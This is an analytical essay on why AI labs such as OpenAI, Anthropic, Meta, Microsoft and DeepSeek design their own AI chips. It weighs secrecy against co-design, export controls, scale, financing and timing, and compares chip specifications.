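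Anthropic can't expect these savings soon. On OpenAI's schedule, a team formed in August 2026 would tape out a chip at the end of 2027 and have large numbers of chips at the end of 2029. Claude might shorten the design work, but it can't make a factory process wafers much faster.

OpenAI's chip design may also not stay secret. 虎嗅网 reports that Anthropic hired Clive Chan, a core member of OpenAI's Jalapeño team, to lead its chip project. OpenAI had kept its chip plans from Nvidia, but then lost one of the people who knew them best to its closest competitor. Nothing suggests that Chan took any documents.

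Anthropic's suppliers might have more reason to object. 东方财富网's *Anthropic上市前推介Claude芯片设计能力 称可缩短定制芯片研发周期* (2026) suggests that the project could complicate relations with Amazon and Nvidia, both investors in the company. The Next Web reported in August that the two companies' chips would remain central to Anthropic's plans, and minimum payments of this size would make that necessary.

### Meta and Microsoft

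Meta and Microsoft had the money to develop their own chips long before any start-up lab did, and both found it hard to make good ones. Meta designed its first MTIA chip in 2020. Reuters reported in March 2025 that Meta had cancelled an inference chip after a small trial went badly, and had ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in 2022 instead. Meta started using an MTIA chip for recommendations in 2024.

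Meta has run recommendation models at enormous scale for years and knows them better than any vendor could. These models also change less abruptly than language models. MTIA's progress with them therefore supports the case for co-design, at least when a company has a stable workload that general chips serve poorly. That progress doesn't help Meta much with its large language models, for which it still relies mainly on GPUs.

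Microsoft announced its first Maia chip in November 2023. The Information reported in June 2025 that the chip was being used only for internal tests, partly because Microsoft had begun designing it before the boom in language models. It also reported that the next chip had slipped by at least six months, into 2026. The causes included staff turnover and late design changes. OpenAI had asked for some of these changes, which made the chip unstable in simulation.

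Those late changes show a drawback of co-design that the Trainium example doesn't. A request that is easy to accommodate while engineers are still choosing an architecture can delay the whole chip once they have written and tested the circuits. OpenAI made major changes to Jalapeño until the day it froze the design, without suffering such a delay. Perhaps its designers could better judge which requests were worth the trouble because they came from colleagues, whereas Microsoft had to weigh the wishes of a very important partner.

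The delayed chip, Maia 200, went into service in January 2026. Microsoft said it did 30% more work per dollar than the company's newest existing hardware and would run OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Its specifications compare reasonably well with Jalapeño's, except in memory bandwidth.

| | Maia 200 | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Peak four-bit arithmetic, quadrillion operations per second | 10 | 13.4 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 7 | 15.4 |
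| Operations per byte | about 1,430 | about 870 |

Maia 200 has less than half the memory bandwidth, so decode with few users should run much more slowly on it. Much of the difference comes from timing, because Maia uses the previous generation of HBM. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI let it learn more about a leading lab's models than any merchant vendor could, but that access didn't bring its chip out early and couldn't provide newer memory.

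Microsoft hasn't given up on designing its own chips. According to Fortune, it said in November 2025 that it planned to rely on them more. It can keep trying because it can fill its data centres with GPUs when a design falls short.

### DeepSeek under export controls

DeepSeek is the most useful case for judging the secrecy argument because it has so few architectural secrets. It publishes its models' weights, its attention kernels and long papers about how the models work, all of which any chip designer can study. If labs designed chips mainly to hide their architectures, DeepSeek would have no reason to design its own.

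DeepSeek is nevertheless developing its own inference chip, according to three people cited in Reuters' *Exclusive-China's DeepSeek developing its own AI chip, sources say* (2026). One of them says the work began about a year before the report. DeepSeek was still in talks with chip-design, foundry and memory companies, and was recruiting engineers without public job listings. It didn't respond to Reuters' request for comment.

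DeepSeek's obvious motive for designing its own chip is supply. US export rules bar Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, and the Chinese government wants its leading technology companies to use domestic alternatives. Huawei has about half of the $50 billion domestic market, but its chips remain well behind Nvidia's best. Unlike a lab in California, DeepSeek can't choose to run everything on the newest GPUs instead, so it can gain from a chip much worse than Jalapeño, provided that the chip is better than what Huawei will sell.

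The same rules also make it harder to build a good chip. According to Reuters, the US bars Chinese designers from the most advanced foreign foundries, and separate restrictions have cut China's access to HBM. Designing a chip in-house would not remove either obstacle. DeepSeek would have to compete for Chinese factory capacity and memory with Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu, which all have their own chips.

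Co-design could be worth more to DeepSeek because a chip that can't have fast memory needs a model that reads less from memory. DeepSeek has already greatly reduced how much its models read. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the cache for a context of 128,000 tokens takes up only about 114 megabytes, which would suit a chip with slower and cheaper memory. DeepSeek has not said that it shrank the cache with its own chip in mind, and a small cache is useful on any hardware.

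DeepSeek could at least pay for a design. Reuters had reported in June that the company expected to raise $7 billion from outside investors, its first time doing so. Reuters' earlier industry estimate put the cost of a design at up to $500 million, or about 7% of that amount.

Less is known about xAI, which relies on Nvidia GPUs. Elon Musk's main chip project is at another of his companies, Tesla. The Information's podcast episode *Trump Lifts Claude Fable 5 Ban, Anthropic Preps Agent in Microsoft Teams* (2026) describes a $55 billion effort there called "Terrafab", which Musk has spoken of as a chip factory. If Tesla builds it, it would address the shortage of manufacturing capacity, which the other companies here can't fix by designing chips.

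### Does secrecy explain who builds a chip?

Anthropic is the strongest evidence that a lab can succeed without hiding its architecture from chip companies. It trained and served Claude on hardware from Google and Amazon, advised one of them on future chips, and still reached the frontier. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion.

Keeping an architecture secret from chip suppliers could still be worth something. Perhaps Google or Amazon did learn useful things from Anthropic, and Claude's lead would have been larger if they hadn't, though nobody can check this. A serious leak should have left some trace, such as a supplier's model adopting an unusual method that only Anthropic had been using. No one has reported such a case, but outsiders know so little about Claude's architecture that they might have missed it.

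The order in which companies started designing chips also suggests that secrecy wasn't the main motive, since the labs that publish least mostly didn't start first. Google began in 2013, when it published much of its AI research. Meta designed its first chip in 2020 and later released its Llama models openly. DeepSeek began in about 2025, a year before Anthropic, one of the most secretive labs, formed a team. Only OpenAI's timing, with a start in 2024, fits the secrecy explanation reasonably well.

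Co-design is a better explanation, because every one of these companies gives it as a reason or has clearly practised it. But a lab can get some of it from a supplier, as with Trainium, and StepFun and DeepSeek got a good deal of it by fitting their models to chips they couldn't change. Owning the design adds the final say over which features go in and who else may use them, and Anthropic went without that control for years.

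### Scale, cash and timing

Whether a lab designs its own chips depends mostly on money. A company starts once its computing bill is large enough and it has the money to wait several years for a result. Google expected its data centres to double in size. Meta and Microsoft were already among the world's largest buyers of servers. OpenAI hired its first chip engineers when ChatGPT was growing fast.

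Anthropic fits this explanation especially well. At the beginning of 2025 its revenue was about $1 billion a year, so a $1 billion chip programme would have used up all of it. By April 2026 its annual revenue was running at over $30 billion, according to NDTV, and the same programme would have cost about 3% of that. Anthropic started considering a chip at about that time.

Anthropic had been large enough to justify its own chip for a while. The break-even point in the earlier example was 67,000 chips, each doing the work of a $40,000 merchant chip. Even if it took five Trainium2 chips to do that much work, the million running Claude at the end of 2025 would have been equivalent to 200,000. But to have its own chip ready by then, Anthropic would have had to start in about 2022, before it had released Claude. In hindsight, the chip would clearly have paid for itself, but betting on it then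 would have been reckless.

Financing also favored using chips designed by other companies. Amazon and Google gave Anthropic capital as well as chips, and lenders are comfortable financing TPUs. Forkast reports that companies set up by Apollo and Blackstone have borrowed $71 billion to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic, and that Broadcom has guaranteed part of the chips' later value for about $30 billion of that debt. OpenAI had much more trouble financing a chip that nobody else can use.

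These arrangements also make it harder for a lab to switch to its own chip later. If a lab owes a cloud company $10 billion a year whether or not it uses the capacity, moving that work to its own chip for $6 billion a year would raise its total costs to $16 billion. The chip saves money only on work beyond what the lab has already promised to pay for. Anthropic owes its three cloud suppliers at least $276 billion, so the savings from its own chip will mostly have to come from growth in its computing needs.

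DeepSeek is the exception. It started earlier than you would expect of such a small company, and export controls are enough to explain why.

Scale and cash explain who starts a chip programme much better than who ends up with a good chip. Meta and Microsoft had more money than OpenAI and started years earlier, but OpenAI's first chip has outperformed Nvidia's Blackwell generation in tests. Skill is a more likely reason for OpenAI's result. OpenAI hired people who had built TPUs, gave them a single purpose, and worked with a partner that had implemented Google's chips for a decade. It also started late enough to know that large language models were worth designing for, while Microsoft's first designers had to guess.
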